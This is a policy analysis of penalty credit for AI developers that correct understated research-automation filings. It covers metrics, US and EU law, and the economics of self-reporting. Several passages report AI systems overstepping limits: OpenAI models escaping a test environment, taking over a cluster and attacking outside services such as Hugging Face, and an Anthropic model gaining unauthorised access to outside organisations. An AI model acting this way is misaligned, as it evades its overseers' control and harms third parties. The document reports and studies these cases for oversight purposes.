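# Penalty credit for AI developers that correct inaccurate reports on research automation

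## What would AI developers report about research automation, and how could a report be wrong?

The largest AI developers now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. Research automation is the share of a developer's research and development that AI systems carry out, together with the resulting speed-up. Lawmakers increasingly require these developers to report to government, and some proposals would add research automation to what they must report. A developer that later finds a mistake in its report can correct it or keep quiet. Regulators in other fields try to encourage correction with penalty credit, which reduces or waives the penalty for an error that the company reported and corrected itself. For research automation, penalty credit could bring understatements to light earlier, or it could reward developers for understating first and correcting late.

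AI research consists of several kinds of work, and AI systems can take over some of them long before others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026), a paper written mainly at the research organisation GovAI, describes a pipeline in which researchers generate and rank ideas, design experiments, run them, and analyse the results. A company's automation can range from asking a chatbot for hypotheses, which covers a small part of this pipeline, to having teams of AI agents work on every stage, which covers nearly all of it.

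### Why governments want to see it

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by the count of the Washington think tank IFP, signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP examined the letter's premises and found empirical support, with considerable uncertainty, for the claim that companies are getting close to full automation. It found the dangers harder to measure but thought them serious enough to prepare for.

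Faster research could give AI models dangerous abilities, such as helping people design viruses, before anyone has built defences against them. It could also outpace the companies' own controls, which already fail at times. In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services. IFP also worries that a company whose internal models become far more capable than the ones it sells could gain a lopsided advantage over everyone else, in the economy or in cyber operations.

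There is still dispute over how much today's partial automation speeds up AI development. IFP noted that Anthropic's own benchmarks show a steeper trend since its Mythos models, while the research group Epoch AI, as of August 2026, saw no recent speed-up in its independent tests. Outsiders have trouble settling this because the companies hold most of the evidence.

### What a developer could measure

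Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking research automation. Some come from experiments, such as comparisons of AI systems and people on research tasks. Others come from asking staff how much faster they work with AI, or from tracking how researchers spend their hours, how many defects turn up in AI-written output, and how often an AI system has tried to subvert the work. The rest come from the company's financial records and internal rules. No single metric tracks automation perfectly, so Chan and colleagues suggest reading several together.

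For confidential reporting to government they pick out four candidates. Two concern conduct: how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and incidents of subversion. The other two are closer to accounting. One is the distribution of compute, meaning how the company divides its chips' calculations among training, evaluation, experiments, serving customers, and internal inference, which is the running of models for the company's own use, including its coding and research agents. If internal inference grows faster than customer use, AI systems are probably doing more of the research. The other is the capital share of research spending:

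$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

A developer that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. If it raises compute spending to $8 billion and holds the rest steady, the share rises to 80%. That rise could come from agents taking over work, higher chip prices, or one very large training run, and a regulator cannot tell which from the ratio alone. Compute distribution is also hard to compare across companies, because they organise research differently and may classify the same activity differently.

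Developers have started to publish figures, which depend heavily on definitions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers topics including how well the company's coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming work over many steps) do on research tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks the agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

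OpenAI cautioned against concluding that its agents became twice as good in seven months. It had used an updated method for the comparison, and its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. If researchers learn which tasks the agents tend to fail and stop delegating them, the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve. The 46% figure is the success rate on tasks that staff chose to delegate, not a share of OpenAI's research.

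OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September instalment under the same main title, estimates that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour. It acknowledges that its counts cover most but not all agent use, and that its success rates leave out tasks whose outcome the company's AI classifier could not determine. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated its model Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February and 26% by August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic's index relies partly on ratings that Claude itself generates. Because the companies measure different things, they can't be ranked by comparing OpenAI's 46% with Anthropic's 26%.

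### The reporting schedule that ARI proposes

The fullest proposal for making such measures a legal duty comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group. Its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (a chip's basic arithmetic steps). ARI expects the compute threshold to become outdated as training becomes more efficient, and wants the regulator to review it on a fixed schedule.

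The schedule is modeled on the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, which requires listed companies to report every quarter and to announce major events in between. AI developers would likewise file quarterly reports on the automation of their research. They would also report any material change within four business days of discovering it, even if it happened earlier.

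ARI wants the filings to rest on numbers that an auditor can check. The main example is the share of compute devoted to autonomous work, which developers would report for each of four broad categories of activity. Developers' own estimates, such as "researcher-equivalent hours", which convert AI output into human working time, could only supplement the auditable numbers. The distinction is sensible because an examiner can add up the hours in a computing cluster's logs, but has little evidence for checking an estimate of how long a person would have needed.

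Developers would also have to report on human review. ARI's test of meaningful oversight includes whether people can and do step in before AI output enters the wider research process, and whether a supervisor can still assess that output properly given its volume and speed. Along with the test, developers would report a number, such as the fraction of autonomous outputs that a person examined.

The filings would be confidential, with public summaries only for the category on safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would publish aggregated findings. Developers would have to keep internal records, and the regulator could examine those records or send in an accredited outside verifier if a filing warranted a closer look. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements and failures to keep records, but protect developers that correct their own errors in good faith.

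ARI leaves the measurement rules, and presumably the exact meaning of "autonomous", to the regulator. An agent that works alone for nine hours after a researcher typed one sentence may or may not count as autonomous. Until a regulator decides, two honest companies could report very different shares.

### How 48% becomes 30%

Below, a "filing" is a public or confidential report that a developer must submit to a government body, so OpenAI's voluntary publications are not filings. An "understatement" is a filed figure or statement that indicates less research automation than the developer's records support, whether or not it is deliberate.

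Suppose a developer used 100 million chip-hours for research in the first quarter. Its job logs show that agents working autonomously, under the regulator's definition, used 48 million of those hours. Its filing gives the share as 30%, an understatement that leaves out 18 million hours. If the developer later files 48% for the first quarter, that is a correction, meaning a later filing that replaces a statement that was wrong when it was made.

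Now suppose that 30% was right for the first quarter, and that the agents then took on more work until the share reached 48% in the second. The new figure is an update, because the facts changed and the earlier statement was right when made. In both cases the regulator sees 30% and then 48%, so a developer whose first-quarter figure was wrong can leave it uncorrected, file 48% for the second quarter, and let the regulator believe that automation grew.

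A simple mistake could explain the missing 18 million hours. An analyst might add up the agents' hours on two clusters and forget the third, though the 100 million total includes all three. Or the software that sorts jobs might classify them by the account that launched them, so experiments that an agent started through a researcher's login end up in the human column. Chan and colleagues see categorising the uses of compute as the main practical challenge in this metric, which suggests that misclassification will be the more common mistake.

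A weak method can make a report just as wrong, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the developer ignores its job logs and surveys its researchers about what portion of their compute went to agents working alone. The researchers remember the sessions they started but forget the agents that those sessions launched. Their answers average 30%, which is too low even though the average is calculated correctly.

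Experts using careful methods also reach very different estimates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks studying the speed-up at Anthropic and estimated that improvement on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Experts disagree just as much about how staff productivity translates into overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what it had observed. By contrast, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough.

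So a low number from a contestable method is an understatement only when the developer's records support a higher figure, as the invented developer's job logs do. If the records fit a range of figures and the developer reports the lowest, it has made a choice of method that a regulator would struggle to call an error.

Careless checking is a failure at a later stage, when the company already has an easy way to catch an innocent mistake but doesn't use it. For example, the analyst again forgets the third cluster, but this time the company's internal dashboard, which managers look at every week, shows 48%. The officer who signs the filing never compares it with the dashboard. Or an engineer writes to say that 30% looks low, and nobody opens the message until the deadline has passed.

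In the worst case, managers have seen the 48% figure and report 30% anyway. They can reach 30% without inventing data if they tell staff to count a job as autonomous only when no human looked at its output, even though they know the regulator's definition is wider.

The regulator receives the same 30% figure in every case. An innocent developer differs from a dishonest one in what its staff knew and when, and the evidence of that is in messages and logs on the company's own systems.

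Real statements can be harder to classify than invented ones. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

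On this account, the public sentence was not false, because Anthropic's best estimate was below two and METR's calculation did not contradict it. But anyone who read only the public version would have inferred a lower figure than the private version warranted. If the central estimate had been 2.1, the same sentence would have been an understatement, and readers outside the company could not have noticed.

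### What a developer gains from a low figure

The most obvious gain from an inaccurate report is avoiding government intervention. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for this reason, and that outsiders would find the figures hard to verify. Under ARI's scheme, a striking filing could lead to an examination, and the findings could result in stricter reporting obligations for the developer.

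A low figure can also keep safeguards from taking effect. Several developers have safety policies with thresholds for research automation. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues described Anthropic's threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. That is a doubling of pace, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters. Google DeepMind recommends high security measures for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. ARI proposes putting such thresholds into binding frameworks, along with conditions for halting development.

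Safeguards can disrupt research. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and confined work on it to higher-security environments. In the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, fell by a further 59.2%. OpenAI moved chips to other models, and the increase there offset about 85% of the decline. A threshold for research automation might be more disruptive, because it could restrict the agents that do the research and not just one model under study.

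A third motive for inaccurate reporting is to keep information from rivals, which a developer may want to do even if it has no wish to avoid regulation. Compute figures reveal how much compute a company has and how productively it uses it. Many frontier developers stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. When METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Confidential filing would weaken this motive but not remove it, because government files can leak, and when a law covers only a handful of developers, even aggregate figures reveal something about each.

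Developers also have reasons to want a high figure. Impressive automation helps them sell agents and attract recruits, and OpenAI has argued that companies, itself included, should have to track their progress publicly. The same company can want a high figure in its marketing and a low one in its confidential filing. Giving both is risky, because if it tells customers that its agents do half its research and tells the government that they do 30%, the regulator has a good reason to ask for the job logs.

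## What happens today when a developer corrects an inaccurate filing?

No law yet requires an AI developer to tell a government how much of its research is done by AI. Several laws require reports on risk, and they are the best guide to how governments would treat a corrected filing on research automation. By ARI's count, three US states have enacted safety laws for frontier AI developers. Under those laws, a developer that makes an honest and reasonable mistake generally won't be fined, whether or not it corrects the mistake. A developer that was careless or dishonest risks the same maximum fine whether it comes forward or is caught.

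### What developers file in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and a transparency report with each new model. Every three months they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. These summaries are the closest existing equivalent of the filings that ARI proposes.

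SB 53 prohibits developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate how well they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases the fine on the severity of the violation and caps it at $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue. A single fine is therefore less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face one.

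Earlier drafts of SB 53 were tougher. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. They also took developers' risk assessments of internal models out of public view, so independent researchers cannot spot mistakes in them.

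New York and Illinois copied most of this. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and directs the quarterly summaries to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), they go to the state's emergency management agency. Both laws use California's false-statement ban and its exception almost word for word, but raise the maximum fine to $3 million for second and later violations.

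Illinois also requires an annual outside audit starting in 2028. The audit covers the whole section of the law that requires quarterly summaries and bans false statements, and the auditor can see any materials it reasonably needs. A developer that leaves a wrong summary uncorrected therefore runs some risk that an auditor will find the error and describe it in a report that goes to the attorney general.

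### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would set national rules for the same companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, a Democratic congressman was pushing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early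 January 2027 will lapse.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to send their quarterly summaries to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its ban on false statements is narrower than the states' bans. It covers inaccuracies only in the public transparency report that accompanies a new model, and only if the developer knows about them, so it would not apply to a false quarterly summary. The Justice Department could still prosecute a deliberate lie in a summary under the general federal law against false statements to the government, and it might argue that a developer that sends a false summary has not met its duty to send one.

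The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own requirements on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, written for the bill's sponsors, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws this clause targets. If Congress passed the bill as drafted, the only explicit false-statement rules that now cover quarterly summaries would probably disappear.

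| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Any material one about catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Knowing ones in model transparency reports |
| Good-faith exception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per day |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general and those of states that opt in |
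| Incident report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Can amend incident report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Nobody asks for the 48%

The hypothetical developer that reported 30% autonomous compute when its job logs showed 48% would not have to report either number under any of these four texts. They all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. These do not include faster research. A developer assessing whether its agents might evade control could mention how much of the research they do, but would not have to.

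New York could ask for the number without passing a new law. The RAISE Act allows the office that administers it to consider additional reporting requirements for information that would help safety and transparency. Its examples, such as information following a critical safety incident, are not closely related to research automation, but the list is not exhaustive. A developer would probably challenge such a rule in court. The FRONTIER bill would probably override the rule, because the bill's ban on state requirements covers disclosures about a model's capabilities and deployment when they relate to catastrophic risk.

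### Which mistakes are violations?

The developer might volunteer the 30% figure in its quarterly summary to California as evidence that people still direct most of its research. That would arguably be a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, so the ban could apply.

If an analyst forgot a computing cluster despite sensible checks, the good-faith exception protects the developer even if it never corrects the error, because the exception concerns what was reasonable when the developer made the statement. If the developer discovers the error a month later, SB 53 does not expressly require it to tell anyone. But it can't repeat the 30% figure in good faith in its next summary.

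The exception doesn't cover carelessness, because it requires a statement to be reasonable as well as made in good faith. The officer who signed the summary without looking at the company's dashboard may have acted in good faith, but the statement wasn't reasonable. A manager who knew about the 48% meets neither condition. In both cases the developer faces a fine of up to $1 million, and a correction gives the attorney general the evidence. Since the fine depends on severity, an attorney general or a court could reduce it because of a prompt correction, but the developer can't know in advance whether they will.

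Under the state laws, large developers can also be fined for failing to transmit a "compliant document", and the good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements. A state could therefore argue that a summary that misreports the underlying assessment isn't compliant, even if the mistake was honest. I don't expect this argument to succeed, since it would make the exception nearly useless for the quarterly summaries, but the laws don't rule it out.

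### Amending a report

All four US texts let a developer amend one type of report, the critical safety incident report. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer that discovers more information after its first report "may file an amended report". The FRONTIER bill would require the Under Secretary to set up a way to amend incident reports as necessary. None of the four offers a smaller fine in return, and none stops an attorney general from using the amended version to show that the first one was wrong.

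These clauses seem to exist because a developer that has to report within 72 hours will often learn more later. They also apply to few events. Under the three state laws, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, amounts to a catastrophe, or involves certain kinds of deception by the model. The FRONTIER bill drops the injury requirement, so it would produce more reports and more amendments.

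No amendment clause covers the quarterly summaries. California's and Illinois's provisions on them mention "written updates, as appropriate", but this appears to refer to changes in the reporting schedule. A developer can still send a corrected summary, but has no assurance about how the state will treat it.

For the largest companies, the FRONTIER bill comes closer to a correction rule. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed private verifier and respond to each of its assessments in a report to the Under Secretary. The verifier would have to alert the Under Secretary within seven days if it later determines that something in this report is no longer accurate or is materially misleading, so the clause covers both updates and corrections. The developer would then have 21 days to respond.

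The verifier must flag an inaccurate filing, but the developer gets no credit for flagging it first. A material misrepresentation in one of these reports can bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The provision has no good-faith exception and doesn't require that the developer knew about the misrepresentation.

### Does an uncorrected error cost more each day?

Under the FRONTIER bill, each day that a violation continues counts as a separate violation. This is easy to apply to an overdue incident report, which gets later each day, but harder to apply to a false statement.

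A developer could argue that the bill prohibits *making* an inaccurate statement, which happens once, on the day of publication. The government could reply that the bill also prohibits conveying a false impression, and that a report conveys one for as long as it stays on the developer's website. If a transparency report is wrong for 90 days, the maximum fine is $1 million on the developer's reading and $90 million on the government's. I find the developer's reading of the ban on inaccurate statements somewhat more natural, but the government has a serious argument based on the words "convey a false impression."

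Legislators have written a clearer rule for a less important document, the developer's registration. New York and Illinois require large developers to register their names, addresses, owners and contact people. Either state can fine a developer that submits false details $1,000 for each day that it "fails to correct false information". The FRONTIER bill has a similar fine of $10,000 for each day of noncompliance. The state clauses expressly stop the fine from growing once the developer corrects the details. A legislature could use the same wording for risk summaries or research-automation figures, though a developer that finds a year-old error would then owe a year of fines.

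The daily rule would do even less about an honest error that the developer discovers later and hides. The bill's main ban covers statements that a developer "knowingly" makes. A developer that learns in June that its March report was wrong did not knowingly make a false statement in March, so there may be no continuing violation for the daily rule to apply to.

### What ARI's clause leaves open

ARI's blueprint is the only one of the US texts that expressly protects corrections. Under its clause on the quarterly research-automation filings, a developer is "protected" if it finds and fixes its own mistakes in good faith. ARI also says no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone.

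An honest developer would hardly need this clause, because ARI would penalise a false statement only if the developer made it *knowingly*. The clause would matter when the developer and the regulator disagree about what staff knew, or when staff found an error and left it uncorrected for months. ARI does not explain how the clause would work in these cases.

ARI's wording is ambiguous about whether good faith describes the original error or only the correction. It could cover or exclude the manager who saw 48%, reported 30%, and regretted it two quarters later, because the error was deliberate but the correction may be sincere.

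"Protected" could mean that the developer pays nothing or pays less, or that the regulator can't use the correction as evidence. The blueprint sets no discovery date, the day a company is treated as having found an error, so there is no deadline for acting on it. It also doesn't name a cut-off event, such as the start of an investigation, after which a correction earns less. A developer could wait until examiners ask for its job logs, correct the figure the next day, and claim that it found the error itself.

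ARI presents the document as a blueprint and acknowledges that the statutory language will matter, so the gaps are understandable. But the document leaves most of the difficult choices about penalty credit open.

### Credit from one authority does not bind the others

Even if Congress filled the gaps and a federal regulator waived the penalty for a corrected filing, ARI's blueprint would still leave the developer exposed to liability under state law. It gives developers no immunity or safe harbour from that liability, and it lets states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

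The same problem exists within a single state. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the quarterly summaries, but the attorney general decides whether to sue. If the office told a developer that it had nothing to fear from a correction, that assurance would not bind the attorney general. New York splits the roles the same way, and its office must consider passing summaries to the attorney general.

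The FRONTIER bill would let any state attorney general opt in, receive the quarterly summaries and sue over violations. If the US attorney general sues first, states can't bring their own cases over the same violations while that case is pending. But if the US attorney general declines to sue because the developer corrected its report, the bill doesn't stop states from suing. So a developer that wants certainty might even prefer a federal lawsuit that ends in a binding settlement.

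Others can take action against a developer under laws unrelated to these filings. Lau and colleagues describe Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and a proposed class action in which subscribers accuse four AI companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. According to ARI, the Trump administration also regularly uses unspecified criteria to block frontier model releases. A developer about to revise its automation figure upwards may worry less about a $1 million fine than about a blocked release, which a state's penalty credit would not prevent.

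### The EU's fines, and two companies that disclosed

The EU's fines are much larger. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if a provider breaches its duties under the Act, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. Negligence is enough, so the company could be fined for the careless officer's mistake. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

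The Act has no standing requirement to report research-automation figures. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, and the Commission's AI Office can request the information it needs to check compliance. Article 101 does not entitle a provider to a smaller fine for correcting a wrong answer. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so a quick correction might lower the fine by shortening the infringement. Article 99 governs fines by national authorities on other AI businesses, and it does list self-reporting of the infringement as a factor to weigh.

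The first test of these powers involves two companies that disclosed problems themselves. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By August 1, the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

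In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's account of that reporting, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use.

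*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. The decision may slip into January, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all, as *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) noted in October.

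Both companies were disclosing incidents rather than correcting filings, and the Commission's concern is how the agents got out. The case shows that a company can volunteer information and still be investigated, and its lawyers will consider that when someone proposes correcting a figure. The Commission hasn't imposed a fine, so the case doesn't yet show whether it would reduce one for openness.

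OpenAI also could not count on keeping the break-in secret, because Hugging Face could examine its own systems. But when a developer leaves 18 million chip-hours out of a confidential filing, no outside victim has evidence of them.

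## Why would a smaller penalty lead a developer to correct an error?

A developer that corrects an old filing is certain to bear the costs of doing so, while one that stays silent pays only if the regulator finds the error. Economists have studied this choice since at least the 1980s, mostly for polluting factories, and have worked out how much smaller the penalty must be to make reporting one's own violation worthwhile.

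### The price of owning up

The standard answer comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, a regulator examines each firm with probability *p*. An examination always reveals whether the firm broke the rule, and a violator pays a fine *F*. Firms care only about average cost, so a 5% chance of a $1 million fine is as bad for them as a certain loss of $50,000. A firm breaks the rule if it gains at least *pF* by doing so.

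Now the regulator makes an offer. Any violator that reports itself pays a smaller penalty *s* for certain, and the regulator does not examine it. A violator that stays silent still faces *pF* on average, so it reports if *s* is no greater than *pF*. A firm deciding whether to break the rule can foresee all this, and knows that it will end up paying whichever is lower:

$$\text{expected cost of a violation} = \min(s,\; pF)$$

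If the regulator sets *s* equal to *pF*, this cost is still *pF*, as it was before the offer, so the same firms break the rule. But now the violators report themselves, and the regulator only has to examine the firms that reported nothing.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms break the rule and that an examination costs $100,000. Without the offer, the regulator examines 5% of firms, or 50, and spends $5 million. On average, it catches ten violators and collects $10 million. With the offer, all 200 violators come forward and pay $50,000 each, which is also $10 million in total. The regulator then examines 5% of the other 800 firms, or 40, and saves $1 million.

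At a 5% chance of detection, the certain penalty for reporting a violation has to be 95% below the threatened one. A programme that cuts fines in half would persuade only violators that put their chance of detection at 50% or more. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real programmes often make the mistake of offering only modest reductions when the chance of punishment is well below one.

Companies that dislike risk are easier to persuade, because they would pay more than $50,000 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $1 million. Examiners' errors have the opposite effect. If examiners miss a real violation 40% of the time, a violator that stays silent loses only $30,000 on average, so the penalty for owning up has to fall to match.

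A violator might also confess to less than it did. Kaplow and Shavell handle this in a second version of the model, in which violations differ in seriousness. Let *S* be the reduced penalty for the worst violation and *sᵢ* the reduced penalty for a lesser one. To stop the worst violators from confessing to the lesser offence, the regulator must still examine those who confess to it with probability

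$$p_i = \frac{S - s_i}{F - s_i}$$

With *F* at $1 million, *S* at $50,000 and *sᵢ* at $10,000, this comes to about 4%, compared with 5% for firms that confess to nothing. So if a developer's logs show 48% and it "corrects" its reported 30% to 33%, it should face nearly the same chance of an examination as if it had left the filing alone.

### What the regulator gets for its discount

Arun Malik's 1993 model of pollution control includes the cost of punishing firms as well as the cost of auditing them, and assumes that monitoring sometimes gives a wrong reading. Heyes (2000) reports in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* that, in this model, a self-reporting rule lets the regulator audit firms less often but makes it punish them more often. Whether society gains depends mainly on whether auditing or punishing is more expensive, how accurate the monitoring is, and how much abatement the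 regulator wants. Punishing a firm that has confessed is probably cheaper, because the regulator needs less evidence and the firm is less likely to fight the penalty. Murphy and Stranlund (2005) attribute this point to Malik as well, in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*.

Handling a confession also costs money. In the example above, each violator that comes forward saves the regulator 5% of a $100,000 examination, or $5,000. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula for administrative costs, this saving disappears once it costs more than about $5,300 to process a report and collect the payment. Handling a corrected compute figure would probably cost more than that, if only because officials would have to redo any analysis that used the old figure.

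Corrections by AI developers would save regulators little on examinations. The laws cover only a handful of companies, so a regulator could examine most of them every year, and Illinois's annual audits will take place whether or not a company has corrected anything. Kaplow and Shavell describe a similar case in traffic policing. If some drivers reported their own illegal turns, the police would still need about as many officers at the roadside to watch the others.

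Early repair is a better reason for giving penalty credit. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, considers violations whose damage the firm can clean up. In this model, a firm that reports itself always cleans up, while a silent firm does so only if the regulator catches it. If the regulator detects 5% of violations, 95% of the damage from silent firms is never cleaned up. Stafford (2008), reviewing these models in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, points out that self-reporting can therefore be worthwhile even if it saves no enforcement money.

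A developer cleans up a wrong filing by reporting the correct number. The value of that number depends on when the regulator receives it and what officials would do with it. If the regulator learns in May that the first-quarter share was 48%, it can send examiners or ask about human review while the agents are still doing the same work. If it learns a year later, the correction mainly fixes the record of the trend. That is still useful, because a regulator that believes automation rose from 30% to 48% in one quarter will expect the wrong figure for the next, but it justifies a smaller reduction in the penalty.

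### When the developer already knows the figure is wrong

Kaplow and Shavell's violators lose nothing by coming forward except the reduced penalty. A developer would usually lose more. Call these other costs *c*. The developer comes out ahead by correcting its filing only if

$$s + c < pF$$

The costs in *c* include the staff and lawyers who prepare the correction, closer scrutiny of later filings, lawsuits by other authorities, and damage to the company's reputation. If the true figure crosses a threshold in a safety framework, *c* also includes the resulting safeguards. Only the extra cost of coming forward counts, because a developer that stays silent may face some of the same consequences if the regulator finds the error. If safeguards would cost $10 million and the chance of detection is 5%, staying silent has an expected safeguard cost of $500,000, so coming forward adds $9.5 million.

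With a fine of $1 million and a 5% chance of detection, *pF* is $50,000. Even a full waiver, which makes *s* zero, is not enough to make correcting the error worthwhile if *c* exceeds $50,000, and a few weeks of outside lawyers' time could cost that much. If the fine instead accrues at $1 million a day and the error has stood for 90 days, *F* is $90 million and *pF* is $4.5 million. A full waiver then gives the developer a reason to correct the error unless *c* is above $4.5 million.

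The table shows the smallest cut in the fine that would make correcting at least as cheap as staying silent.

| Threatened fine | Chance of detection | Expected fine if silent | Cut needed if *c* is zero | Cut needed if *c* is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5% | $50,000 | 95% | No cut is enough |
| $1 million | 50% | $500,000 | 50% | No cut is enough |
| $90 million | 5% | $4.5 million | 95% | 96% |
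| $90 million | 50% | $45 million | 50% | 51% |

If the fine is $1 million and the other costs of coming forward are $1 million, penalty credit doesn't work at any chance of detection below 100%. Credit can at most cancel the fine, and $1 million is very little for companies of this size. To make credit work, a legislature has to raise the fine, raise the chance of detection, or lower the other costs of coming forward.

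The developer's decision depends on its own estimate of *p*, not the official examination rate. Kaplow and Shavell note that some people don't report because they know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely, and others because they underestimate the risk. If only one analyst knows about the forgotten cluster, the developer might think 1% realistic. If forty engineers have seen the correct dashboard, the estimate should be much higher, because any of them could tell the regulator.

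*c* probably grows with the size of the error. Correcting a filed share from 30% to 31% takes a developer little more than paperwork. Correcting it to 48% invites questions about the rest of the filing and might trigger safeguards. The same waiver could therefore bring in many trivial corrections and miss the ones regulators most want. A flat fine makes this worse, because the penalty is the same for hiding 18 points as for hiding one.

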